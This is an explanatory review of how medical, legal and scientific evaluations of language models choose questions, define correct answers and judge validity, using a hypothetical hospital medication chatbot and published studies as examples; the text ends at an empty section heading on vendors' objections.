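# Reporting standards and rubric validity in medical, legal and scientific evaluations of language models

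## What an evaluation study measures and how its validity is judged

A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that produces text in reply to text. People ask these programs medical, legal and scientific questions, and a wrong reply can be as well written as a right one. In an evaluation study, researchers give a language model a set of questions or tasks and judge its responses. Many studies use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule that anyone can use to compare models. Others are local, such as a law faculty marking a model's answers to last year's exam papers.

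The score in an evaluation study is usually easy to compute, and most disputes are about what it means. For example, passing a medical licensing exam does not show that a model would be useful on a hospital ward.

### From intended use to claim

Suppose a hospital is considering a chatbot to answer questions about medication. Its staff ask it 1,000 such questions, and graders mark 830 of the answers right and 170 wrong.

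An evaluation study should start with an intended use: who will ask the chatbot for help, about what, and what they will do with the reply. The same 1,000 questions might suit a study of ward nurses who can ring the pharmacy to check, but not one of patients at home at night deciding whether to take a second tablet. Researchers then take the questions from a source such as an exam, a textbook or the pharmacy's own log. The responses depend on the chatbot's version, its settings and the instructions that accompany each question.

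To judge whether a response is right, the hospital needs a reference standard to compare it with, such as an answer key, a guideline or the verdict of an expert panel. For longer answers, researchers often write a rubric, a list of criteria usually with points attached, though a rubric can miss the errors it is meant to catch. The grader, a person or another language model, applies the reference standard or rubric to each response. This produces the score, here 83%. The claim is whatever someone then asserts based on that score.

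Broader claims need more evidence. "The chatbot got 830 of these questions right" needs only careful grading against a sound reference standard. "The chatbot has a good knowledge of medication" also needs questions that cover the subject. "Nurses can safely use the chatbot" needs much more, including evidence about nurses.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a shorter chain: a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. This chain starts from an ability, but a hospital has to start one step earlier, with the intended use, because the use determines which abilities matter and how bad a given mistake would be.

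### Validity, reliability, reporting and bias

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is said to measure. Psychologists use "construct" to mean a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or reasoning ability. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that users care less about how a system does on a particular mathematics benchmark than about whether it can do mathematics.

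Reliability is the degree to which repeated grading or repeated runs give the same result. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists three ways to check it in language models: repeating a question, rewording it, and seeing whether items meant to measure the same quality agree. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an earlier study that gave an anxiety questionnaire to 12 models, varying the form of the test and the order of the answer options, and found acceptable reliability for only six.

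A study can be reliable but not valid. If the hospital's answer key contains an outdated maximum dose, graders will mark the same correct answers wrong on every run. The reverse can also happen to some extent. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* cites a comparison of two tests of moral attitudes, which found reasonable validity but low reliability. A score that varies between runs can be right on average, but no single run deserves much trust.

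A chatbot's total score can also stay the same while its answers to individual questions change. If the hospital runs its 1,000 questions twice and the chatbot scores 830 both times, it might have missed the same 170 questions in each run, or a completely different 170. In the second case, it switched between right and wrong on 340 questions. The score looks perfectly reliable in both cases, but a nurse who asks a question only once would have reason to care whether the answer changes from run to run.

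The remaining two properties belong to the study as a whole. Reporting quality is how fully and clearly a study's authors state what they did, and reporting guidelines such as TRIPOD-LLM and CHART exist to improve it. Risk of bias is the chance that a study's design or conduct pushed its result away from the truth, however fully the authors reported it. The standard account of bias comes from medical trials. *Assessing risk of bias in included studies* (Higgins, Altman and Sterne, 2017) defines bias as systematic error, which would make a study reach the wrong answer on average even if it were repeated many times. Random error scatters results around the right answer.

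Good reporting does not lower the risk of bias. Higgins and colleagues describe a trial in which the investigators could not hide from patients which treatment they were getting. Even if the investigators work to the highest possible standard, the patients' knowledge may still distort the result. Similarly, a complete report on the hospital's chatbot could state that its vendor did the grading, but the risk of bias would remain.

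Poor reporting does not prove that a study is biased. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a review of programs that predict a dangerous blood-pressure disorder of pregnancy, used an older risk-of-bias tool instead of its newer version for AI. Many of the reviewed studies predated the newer version and left out details it requires, so ratings from the newer tool would mostly have reflected missing information.

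The worst reporting failure is to describe a method that nobody carried out. *Randomized trials published in some Chinese journals* examined trials whose authors called them randomised and found that only about 7% met the criteria for genuine randomisation. Nearly all earlier assessments had relied on the methods described in the articles, and some had concluded that genuine trials were becoming more common. Readers would have had trouble identifying the genuine trials from the articles alone.

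### Evidence that a score measures what it should

The idea of construct validity comes from an American Psychological Association committee that set out in the early 1950s to decide what a test's makers should investigate before publishing it. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains the result. Testers can establish content validity by showing that the items are a fair sample of a defined body of material. They can assess concurrent validity by comparing scores with an outside measure taken at about the same time, and predictive validity by comparing them with one taken later. Construct validity matters when no outside measure or body of material adequately defines the quality being tested.

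Their worked example is a test, X, that might measure proneness to anxiety. Scores on X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam, but X could just as well measure academic ambition. X also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. These results are not what we would expect if X measured ambition, so they rule out that interpretation. The case that X measures anxiety therefore depends on both the présence of expected correlations and the absence of correlations that an anxiety test should not have.

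Psychologists now mostly treat content, agreement and prediction as kinds of evidence for a single judgement. They attach validity to an interpretation of a score for a stated use, not to the test itself. On this view, the hospital should ask whether a score of 83% on its 1,000 questions supports letting nurses use the chatbot. The three kinds of evidence help answer that question in different ways.

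Content evidence would show that the questions resemble what nurses ask. The questions can fall short by leaving out something important, such as children's doses, or by requiring something irrelevant, such as skill at multiple-choice tests.

Agreement evidence would show that chatbots that do well on these questions also do well on other measures of medication knowledge. Researchers collect this kind of evidence most often. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) examined 50 tasks in which researchers used language models as measuring instruments. The researchers checked agreement with another measure in 38 tasks and reported no validation in 8. Of the 42 tasks with some validation, 28 had only one kind.

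Agreement between tests is hard to interpret. Two tests may agree because they share a flaw. If they disagree, Cronbach and Meehl point out, the correlation alone cannot show whether the problem is in one test, the other or the concept both are meant to measure. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether benchmarks with the same supposed subject ranked the models alike. Benchmarks on the same safety topic, such as bias, often ranked them differently. Rankings on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks correlated about as strongly between the two subjects as within each.

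A shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When Desai and colleagues separated benchmarks graded by a language model from the rest, the effect of a shared subject disappeared. So if the hospital's chatbot also does well on a second medication test, and the same kind of model graded both, some of the agreement may come from the grader.

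One benchmark that Desai and colleagues examined, BBQ, is supposed to measure social bias. A typical item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong; the correct answer is that the question can't be answered. A model may pick John because of a stereotype or just because it reasons badly. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues are cautious about interpreting weak agreement, since a concept like safety may have several parts that are not necessarily correlated. They also did not correct for general ability, which could raise a strong model's scores on every benchmark. The BBQ result seems stronger because the questions themselves offer an explanation for it.

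These findings also bear on Kearns's argument that combining many benchmarks should give a better estimate of the underlying ability, even though each benchmark has errors. Averaging reduces errors that differ from one benchmark to the next, but it does not remove an error common to all of them, such as a bias in the grading model.

The hospital most needs predictive evidence, which shows whether scores on the 1,000 questions predict how often the chatbot will mislead staff once it is in use. This evidence is also the slowest to collect. Sun, Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that overall accuracy on exam questions is a poor substitute, because it neither explains how a medical system fails nor predicts how it will do on a new task. They cite a study in which GPT-4, now an old model, passed the Japanese medical licensing exam, but the language models tested sometimes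 chose options that a doctor must never choose.

They propose estimating underlying abilities and predicting performance from those. As a precedent, they cite research in which three factors accounted for 82% of the variation in models' results on 27 tasks. Kearns cautions that a language model's size predicts its performance so strongly that a factor extracted from benchmark scores tends to become a stand-in for size. Kearns proposes a statistical model that separates ability from size, and it predicted scores on held-out benchmarks better than existing methods did. That result does not show that the method can predict how a language model will perform on a hospital ward.

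### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark developers attend to these issues. They started with 46,114 articles published from 2018 to 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a small language model, GPT-4o mini, screened them down to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445. For each benchmark, a reviewer filled in a questionnaire on the phenomenon, the task, the metric and the claims. Two reviewers independently read a random 46 of the articles, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give, so the study's percentages are less exact than their decimal places suggest.

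Authors defined what they were measuring in 78.2% of the articles, though about half of the definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3% of the articles, all the questions came from readily available datasets, and in another 27.0% some did. Exact match was the main scoring method, used at least partly in 81.3%. Only 16.0% of the articles gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Evidence of construct validity, whether or not it was adequate, appeared in 53.4%, and some of it was only an argument that the tasks were realistic.

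The reviewers also asked whether authors' claims stayed within the scope of their own definitions, and answered yes for 435 entries and no for 18. Open overclaiming therefore seems to be rare, at least by the authors' own standards, but much of the reason may be that loose definitions are easy to stay within.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, each with a short checklist:

1. Define the phenomenon, say what the definition leaves out, and measure its components separately.
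2. Measure only that phenomenon, and control for unrelated demands such as a strict output format.
3. Choose questions that represent the whole task.
4. When reusing an older dataset, report its weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions.
5. Prepare for contamination (test questions turning up in a model's training data) by checking for it and holding some questions back.
6. Justify the sample size, report uncertainty, and compare models statistically.
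7. Analyse the errors, and ask whether they come from a lack of the ability in question or from something else.
8. Justify the benchmark's validity, from the definition through to the claim.

They apply the list to GSM8K and judge it a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, though it has no error analysis and probably some contamination. They are more doubtful about treating its scores as a measure of general logical reasoning.

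The review has limits for readers interested in medicine or law. It covers computer science conference papers, and Bean and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss benchmarks from specialist venues and industry. The recommendations are the reviewers' own synthesis of what they read, and nobody has yet shown that benchmarks built to the checklist predict real performance better than others do. Still, most of the items are hard to dispute, and a hospital could apply them to its own 1,000 questions at modest cost.

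If a model answers 830 of 1,000 questions correctly, a hospital needs to know more than the score to decide what it can conclude. It might start with the errors. The 170 wrong answers could all be slips over brand names that any nurse would notice, or a dozen of them could be tenfold overdoses. The score would be 83% in either case, and it would also be 83% if the questions came from a student quiz or the graders had used last year's guideline.

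## Choosing the questions

The hospital's chatbot scored 83% on its 1,000 questions, but on a different 1,000 it might have scored 60% or 98%. Every study draws its questions from a pool called the sampling frame, and a score is evidence about that pool.

### Where questions come from

Most questions come from one of five sources, and each represents a different population.

| Source | What the questions represent | What is often missing |
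|---|---|---|
| Licensing exams | What examiners think a new professional should know | Messy cases and incomplete information |
| Items written by researchers | What the writers consider important | Anything the writers didn't think of |
| Search queries | What people type into a search engine | Personal details and follow-up questions |
| Records of real use | What current users of one service ask it | People who don't use that service |
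| Difficult or adversarial prompts | Cases where the writers expect a model to fail | Any sign of how common such cases are |

Researchers like exams because they come with an answer key and a pass mark. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, looked at the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years. In 60% of them, researchers had tested models on public benchmarks built from medical exams. Alaa and colleagues point out that examiners have spent decades refining licensing exams by observing how people perform, and they see no compelling reason to assume the exams work the same way for language models. A person who knows the right dose for a textbook patient can probably also read a drug chart, but we can't assume the same of a model.

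Questions written by researchers can be closer to practice, though writers tend to simplify them. *PLawBench* (2026), which introduces a legal benchmark, criticises earlier ones for borrowing from bar and judicial exams or deliberately simplifying their tasks, even though real users' questions are often ambiguous.

Records of real use are the best source of questions if they come from the same kind of people doing the same tasks that the evaluation is meant to cover, but they seldom do. A hospital pharmacy's phone log, for example, contains questions that nurses thought were worth a call. Nurses might ask a chatbot about much smaller things, or things they would be embarrassed to ask a pharmacist.

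### How many studies use real patient data

A 2025 systematic review in JAMA covered 519 studies of language models in healthcare, dating from January 2022 to February 2024. Only 5% used real patient care data. The others relied on material such as exam questions, invented cases and questions written by experts. The most common task was testing medical knowledge, which 44.5% of studies did. Only one study looked at writing prescriptions.

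*LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer, higher count. It found 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,048 (23%) used real patient data, 1,857 used simulated scenarios and 1,704 used exam-style tasks. Only 19 of the studies with real patient data were prospective randomised trials.

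The share may well have risen, but the two reviews searched and sorted the literature differently, so the difference between 5% and 23% does not measure the change. Among reviews of single specialties, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* found real patient data in 24% of 187 studies, and another 26% gave too little detail for the reviewers to tell. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* found it in 32% of 31 studies.

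Chen and colleagues collected 1,046 head-to-head comparisons between models and people. The models did better in 33% of them. The outcome depended strongly on how realistic the task was and how well trained the people were.

Real data can still be unsuitable for an evaluation. Most of the infectious disease studies that used patient records were retrospective, so the selection of patients may have been biased. Intensive care records are also a poor guide to what patients ask at home.

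### Testing an exam benchmark against patient notes

Alaa and colleagues also tested whether models' scores on exam questions predict their performance on real cases. They used MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from the United States medical licensing exam. For each question whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis, they searched the records of a large academic medical centre for ten progress notes in which a physician had listed that answer under "Assessment and Plan". They then ran seven models on both the questions and the matching cases.

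The paper's main measure was how often a model got the real cases right when it had answered the matching exam question correctly. If MedQA were a perfect predictor, this would be close to 100%. The last column of the table below is derived from the other three, assuming they all cover the same questions, and does not appear in the paper.

| Model | Exam questions right | Real cases right | Real cases right, if exam question right | Real cases right, if exam question wrong (calculated) |
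|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

All seven models did worse on the real cases, and their ranking changed. GPT-4 came second on the exam and second from last on the notes, while Llama 3 rose from sixth to first.

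Alaa and colleagues conclude that knowing a model answered an exam question correctly adds little to knowing its overall accuracy on real cases. This is true of GPT-4, which did about equally well on the real cases whether or not it had answered the exam question correctly. The exam questions seem more informative for some of the other models, judging by the calculated column. PMY MedLlama got 45% of the real cases right after a correct exam answer and about 9% after a wrong one. Even so, no model got more than 56% of the real cases right after a correct exam answer, so a correct answer is a weak basis for trusting a model with patients.

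The cause of the gap is less clear, because several things changed at once. Only MedQA offers a list of possible answers, and every model's accuracy fell when Alaa and colleagues increased the number of options. Exam cases contain only the details needed for the answer, while real notes contain many more medical concepts, often irrelevant ones. MedQA also has proportionally more questions about diagnosis and fewer about treatment. GPT-4's 28% on the real notes partly reflects how often it gave no answer.

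The matching was also loose, since two cases can share a drug and have little else in common. Alaa and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and accept that there may be better ways to judge similarity. The models are now old, so the percentages don't show how current ones would perform, but the method still works. Alaa and colleagues suggest that hospitals run such checks on their own records and publish only the results, which would avoid sharing patient data.

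### What consumer health benchmarks contain

Exam questions clearly differ from what patients ask a chatbot at home. Benchmarks of consumer questions should be closer, but they can overrepresent some kinds of question. Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, sorted the questions in six of these benchmarks. Two contain short search-engine queries, one contains posts from forums where doctors reply, one (HealthBench) contains simulated conversations, and two contain prompts built from wearable-device data. The researchers, who all work at Apple, removed 1,327 questions that seemed to come from health professionals, which left 18,707.

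GPT-5.2 labelled most of the questions by topic, age group, risk and other features, while the wearable-device prompts were labelled using fixed rules. Claude Opus 4.5 also labelled the HealthBench questions as a check, and the two models agreed 90% of the time. Two physicians reviewed a sample of 80 questions and judged 97% of the labels reasonable.

The study compared the mix of questions with American visits to doctors' offices. Managing a chronic disease was the purpose of 5.5% of the questions but the main reason for 39% of visits. Prevention made up 2.7% of questions and 23% of visits. New symptoms accounted for about 24% of both. Only 4.6% of the questions mentioned an older adult and 6.4% a child. Lab results appeared in 5.2% of the questions, and text copied from medical records in 0.6%.

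Some of these contrasts are weaker than they look. People see doctors for things they may never ask a chatbot about, such as a repeat prescription for high blood pressure. Rajkomar and colleagues call the comparison approximate. They also cite an analysis of over 500,000 health conversations on Microsoft Copilot, in which nearly one in five concerned a person's own symptoms or condition. Data like that would probably be a better basis for comparison. The age figures depend on what people mention, so a 75-year-old who doesn't give an age probably counts as a standard adult.

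The wearable-device prompts also inflate the share of low-risk questions. Their developers expanded 857 invented cases into 3,271 prompts, and the labelling rules marked every prompt as low-risk. Overall, 72.7% of the questions were low-risk, compared with about 67% when those prompts are excluded.

The smallest counts are the most worrying. Of the 18,707 questions, 73 are about suicidal thoughts, and 62 of those are forum posts. Only nine come from HealthBench and the wearable-device benchmarks, so there are almost no questions for testing how a chatbot handles a crisis in conversation. Rajkomar and colleagues argue that the benchmarks provide little evidence on whether models do worse in these neglected areas. They propose that every health benchmark come with a profile of its questions, much as reports of clinical trials describe the participants.

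### Selecting and rewording questions

Researchers often change the questions between the sampling frame and the test. Suppose the pharmacy's log holds 20,000 questions and the hospital wants 1,000. Staff might drop questions that are unclear, that depend on the patient's chart, or on which two pharmacists would disagree. Each exclusion has a sensible reason but probably makes the test easier than answering the questions the pharmacy actually receives.

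Rewording can have a similar effect. A nurse might type "she was sick after the 8am one, give it again?" A researcher would turn this into a full sentence with the patient's age, the drug, the dose and the time she vomited. The researcher has then already worked out which facts matter, and that may be the hardest part of the task.

The original question has no safe answer until the nurse says which drug it was. But most benchmarks don't allow a second message. Rajkomar and colleagues found that 91.9% of the questions they examined were single-turn, meaning one question and one reply. Such a test may give no points to a chatbot that asks "Which drug?" and a point to one that guesses, so it can reward behaviour that a hospital would want to prevent.

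Exams carry a particular risk that the model saw the questions in its training data. *Performance of large language models in the Chinese National Medical Licensing Examinations* notes that most medical exam questions may have been publicly available online, and *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in the Polish State Specialization Examination* could not rule out the problem for its own questions. A private pharmacy log avoids this problem as long as it stays private. If a model does much better on published questions than on equally hard ones that researchers have held back, it has probably seen the published ones before.

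### Task selection in law and science

In February 2025 Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, compared four legal AI tools with human lawyers on seven tasks, such as summarising documents and extracting clauses. The vendors chose which tasks to enter. Thomson Reuters entered its tool, CoCounsel, in four tasks, and it averaged 79.5%. A rival tool from the start-up Harvey averaged 77.5% across the six tasks for which it has results. On the four tasks that both tools attempted, however, Harvey's tool averaged 80.6%, slightly higher than CoCounsel. Its overall average is lower mainly because it includes redlining (marking up changes to a contract), where the tool scored 65.0%. The overall averages therefore rank the two tools in the opposite order from their results on the shared tasks, although these gaps are within the margins of error.

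Vendors could also withdraw a tool from any task before publication. Harvey withdrew from a task on searching American company filings, leaving only one tool, which scored 55.2% against the lawyers' 70.1%. LexisNexis withdrew its product from three tasks after Vals AI had written the report. The withdrawn scores are not public, and although they may have been good, a vendor has more reason to withdraw a poor result.

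In science, the choice of task can make the same model look strong or weak. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI benchmark with two sets of questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Olympiad medallists and team coaches wrote short-answer problems for one set. Scientists wrote research problems for the other, each meant to take an expert at least three to five hours. GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's best model, scored 77% on the olympiad set and 25% on the research set. Some of the difference comes from the scoring, since a research answer had to earn seven points out of ten to count as correct.

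The benchmark's developers also selected questions by difficulty. If one of OpenAI's internal models answered an olympiad question correctly, the writer had to change the question. The developers discarded or heavily modified research questions on which a model scored well. Wang and colleagues therefore expect the benchmark to be biased against OpenAI's models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% on the olympiad set, one point behind GPT-5.2. The gap might have been wider on an unfiltered set.

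### What hard questions are good for

Hard questions reveal more errors for the same amount of grading. Suppose that half of the hospital's 1,000 questions were adversarial, written by pharmacists to make the chatbot fail, and half were routine questions from the log. Suppose also that the chatbot got 30% of the adversarial questions wrong (150 errors) and 4% of the routine ones (20 errors). Graders would read about three adversarial answers for each error they found, compared with 25 routine ones.

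The advantage is greater for rare failures. If the chatbot makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 routine questions, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including it. A pharmacist who suspects the problem might find it in an afternoon. The hospital can then ask the vendor to fix it and use the same questions to check whether the fix worked.

But hard questions can't show how often the chatbot will fail in use. The 30% depends on how hard the pharmacists tried to make it fail, and a more inventive team might have reached 60% with the same chatbot.

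Selecting questions that a model fails also tends to select faulty questions. Suppose a set has 1,000 questions, of which 50 have the wrong answer in the key, and a model correctly answers 90% of the other 950. It will fail 95 sound questions, and graders will mark it wrong on nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, usually despite a correct answer. If researchers keep only the failures, faulty questions go from 5% of the set to about a third. Expert review can remove many of the faulty questions, but only if it is thorough.

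*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports physicists' checks of six physics benchmarks, including the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions. On a benchmark of 50 problems in condensed matter theory, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% after experts repaired 29 questions and dropped one. Much of the apparent difficulty had come from faults in the questions or their reference answers.

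For four of the six benchmarks, the physicists examined only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. Faulty questions for which the model had received credit stayed in, so the corrected scores on those four benchmarks are probably somewhat too high.

### Reweighting to the intended use

The hospital's overall error rate was 17%, because it gave equal weight to adversarial and routine questions. Nurses won't ask them in equal numbers. To estimate the error rate in use, the hospital can multiply the rate for each type of question by that type's share of real questions, then add the results. If 2% of real questions are like the adversarial ones, the expected error rate is:

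0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.04 = 0.0452, or about 4.5%

In 10,000 real questions, that would be about 452 errors, with about 60 from the 200 hard questions and 392 from the routine ones.

The hospital could estimate the 2% share by having pharmacists sort a random sample of questions from actual use. The expected error rate isn't very sensitive to this share. It would be 4.3% if the share were 1%, and 5.0% if the share were 4%. The routine error rate matters much more. If it were 2% instead of 4%, the overall rate would fall to about 2.6%. A hospital that wants to know how often its chatbot errs should therefore put most of its effort into routine questions, even though they seem less interesting.

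The calculation also assumes that the test questions of each type resemble the real ones, which is doubtful for the adversarial half. A pharmacist's trick question may be much harder than anything a tired nurse would type, in which case the 30% is too high an estimate for real use.

Reweighting can also change which product looks best. Vals AI's *VLAIR* study of legal research, also from 2025, tested four AI products and a group of lawyers on 200 questions from law firms. Only 14 of the questions involved the law of more than one jurisdiction, and scores on those were 14 points lower on average. If half of a firm's questions are of this kind, it should expect average scores about 6 points lower than the published ones. ChatGPT was the exception, and its score did not drop on these questions. It finished behind the three specialist legal products overall, but all four were within 4 points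 of each other, so ChatGPT might come out ahead for this firm. Fourteen questions is a small sample, so the firm would do well to test more of them before buying.

Reweighting works only if the test includes questions of every type that matters. If none of the hospital's 1,000 questions are about children's doses, the hospital has no error rate to multiply by that type's share, and it will have to collect some of those questions before it lets the children's ward use the chatbot.

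## Defining a correct answer

The hospital has put its 1,000 questions to the chatbot, and graders now need a reference standard to compare the answers with. Authors following CHART, one of the reporting guidelines, should describe this standard, which CHART calls the "ground truth". The term suggests too much certainty when the standard is one person's opinion or last year's guideline.

### Five kinds of reference standard

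| Reference standard | What it settles | When it goes out of date | Where experts differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Which answer the question's writer accepts | When the facts or the law change | One view counts as right and the rest as wrong |
| Clinical guideline | What a professional body recommends for a typical patient | When the body revises it, or new evidence overtakes it | The committee has picked one position, and another country's committee may have picked another |
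| Expert panel | What these experts think of an answer | When professional practice moves on | A majority vote hides the split unless the authors report it |
| Later outcome | What happened to the patient or the court case | Rarely | It can settle a dispute over a diagnosis, but often not one over the best advice |
| Source document | Whether a cited text exists and supports a claim | When someone amends, overrules or withdraws the text | Graders still have to decide what the text means |

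Legal answers can go out of date within weeks. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) asked a legal research tool whether someone under a domestic violence restraining order can be barred from buying a gun in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals region that includes Texas. The tool said yes, which the researchers marked wrong because the Fifth Circuit had struck down the federal ban in 2023. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in June 2024, so anyone who reused the original answer key after that would mark a correct "yes" as an error.

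A legal answer key needs to state the date and jurisdiction for which each answer is correct. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) goes further and argues that a legal claim is reliable only if the authority behind it supports it for the relevant jurisdiction, date, court and stage of the case.

Expert panels can measure preference instead of correctness. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes a study in which law professors compared AI answers with those of other law professors and generally preferred the AI's. The professors judged which answer was better for students, and the study had no known standard of correctness. A clear, well-organised answer could be preferred despite a mistake the panel didn't notice.

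Later outcomes are often a more objective way to judge a diagnosis. If a chatbot calls a headache harmless and a scan the next day shows a bleed, the chatbot was wrong. Outcomes are less reliable for judging advice, because a patient can recover after bad advice or die after good advice. Researchers also learn the outcome mainly for patients who were followed up. If doctors scan only the patients with worrying symptoms, a study of scans will miss any bleeds among those sent home.

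### Guidelines and specialists in medicine

The same medical answers can pass under one standard and fail under another. The Japanese medical licensing exam includes options that candidates should never choose. Under an answer key that gives one point per question, choosing one of these options would count the same as any other wrong answer, but a doctor marking the same answers might fail a model for choosing even one.

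Guidelines also differ from one another. American cardiology societies define hypertension (high blood pressure) as a reading of 130/80 or above, while the European threshold is 140/90. A chatbot that tells a patient with repeated readings of 134/84 that she has hypertension is therefore correct only under the American definition.

A specialist may disagree with a guideline because of details about the patient. Suppose nurses ask a hospital's chatbot for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for 100 adult patients, and it always answers 4 grams, the standard limit. The chatbot scores 100% if its answers are graded against a hospital guideline that sets the same limit for all adults. But a liver specialist who reads the charts might set a lower limit for 30 of the patients because they are very light or have liver disease. The chatbot would score 70% against the specialist's answers.

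The 100% score shows that the chatbot can reproduce the guideline, and the 70% score shows that its answers don't reflect the charts. The second score matters more if nurses will act on the answers. But one specialist's judgment is a weak standard, because a colleague might lower the dose for only 15 of the patients, which would raise the score to 85%. The hospital could ask several specialists to answer independently, and it could report the cases on which they disagree as a separate group.

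Doctors' notes have the same weakness. In Alaa and colleagues' test on real cases, a model would presumably have lost the point for suggesting a drug that was as suitable as the physician's choice but different from it. Some of the drop from exam scores to scores on real cases may therefore come from the reference standard.

### Partly correct, incomplete and refused answers

Even with a reference standard, graders must decide how to score answers that are neither fully right nor fully wrong. Many studies count each of these as either correct or incorrect, and the choice can change both the scores and the ranking. The table shows invented results for the hospital's chatbot (A) and a rival (B) on the same 1,000 questions.

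| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete | 700 | 780 |
| Correct but incomplete | 130 | 20 |
| Refused, or asked for more information | 80 | 10 |
| Wrong | 90 | 190 |
| **Score if only complete answers count** | 70% | 78% |
| **Score if incomplete answers also count** | 83% | 80% |
| **Same, leaving refusals out of the total** | 90% | 81% |

Chatbot A's score ranges from 70% to 90% depending on the scoring rule, even though its answers stay the same. B scores higher than A under the first rule and lower under the other two. B also gives more than twice as many wrong answers as A, which is not obvious from any of the three scores.

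No scoring rule is best for every use. A chatbot is right to ask "Which drug?" before advising on a repeat dose, but it fails if it refuses to give a standard dose printed on the box. An incomplete answer can be harmless, or it can omit an essential warning. Giving half marks for incomplete answers doesn't solve this, because two incomplete answers then score the same as one complete answer and one wrong one. If a study publishes all four counts, readers can apply the rule that suits their purpose.

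### Testing correctness and support separately

Magesh and colleagues used a more careful set of categories to evaluate three products that look up legal documents before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Vendors had advertised such products as avoiding "hallucinations", meaning false information from a language model. The three were Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and two products from Thomson Reuters: AI-Assisted Research, which searches the company's Westlaw legal database, and Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only its practical guides. They also tested GPT-4 without access to any documents.

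The researchers tested the tools on 202 questions: 80 on general legal research, 70 on issues that depend on time or place, 22 with a false premise, and 30 on simple facts such as who wrote a court's opinion. They registered the questions before running the study, so they couldn't later pick the ones that made the tools look bad.

Graders first decided whether an answer was correct. Any false statement made the whole answer incorrect, but a true answer that covered only part of the question counted as correct. For correct answers, graders then checked whether the cited sources supported the main claims.

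The paper illustrates this with the claim that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. An answer that cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right, counts as accurate. An answer that cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, counts as a hallucination even though the claim is true. An answer that cites nothing counts as incomplete, as does a refusal.

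The last column of the table below is calculated from the others.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated equally often, but Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to most questions. When it gave a full answer with sources, the answer was wrong or badly sourced nearly half the time. Reporting only the hallucination rate would therefore have made the two tools look equally reliable. All three legal tools tested hallucinated less often than GPT-4.

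Marking an answer wrong for a single false statement penalizes long answers. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219. If errors were independent and equally common per word, the extra length alone would raise Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate from 21% to about 31%. Westlaw's rate was 44%, so length probably explains only part of the gap.

The support test caught errors that a search for invented cases would miss. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a link to any real case satisfies that in a narrow sense. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by a judge who never existed, it cited a real case by a different judge. But graders checked support only for correct answers, so the study doesn't show how often wrong answers were badly sourced.

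Support isn't always yes-or-no either. A case might support half of a sentence, or all of it but only in one state. Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that a citation to an overruled case may still help a lawyer start researching, though they counted such citations as unsupported. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) mentions that research on citations outside law has similarly criticized yes-or-no scoring.

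### The vendors' objections

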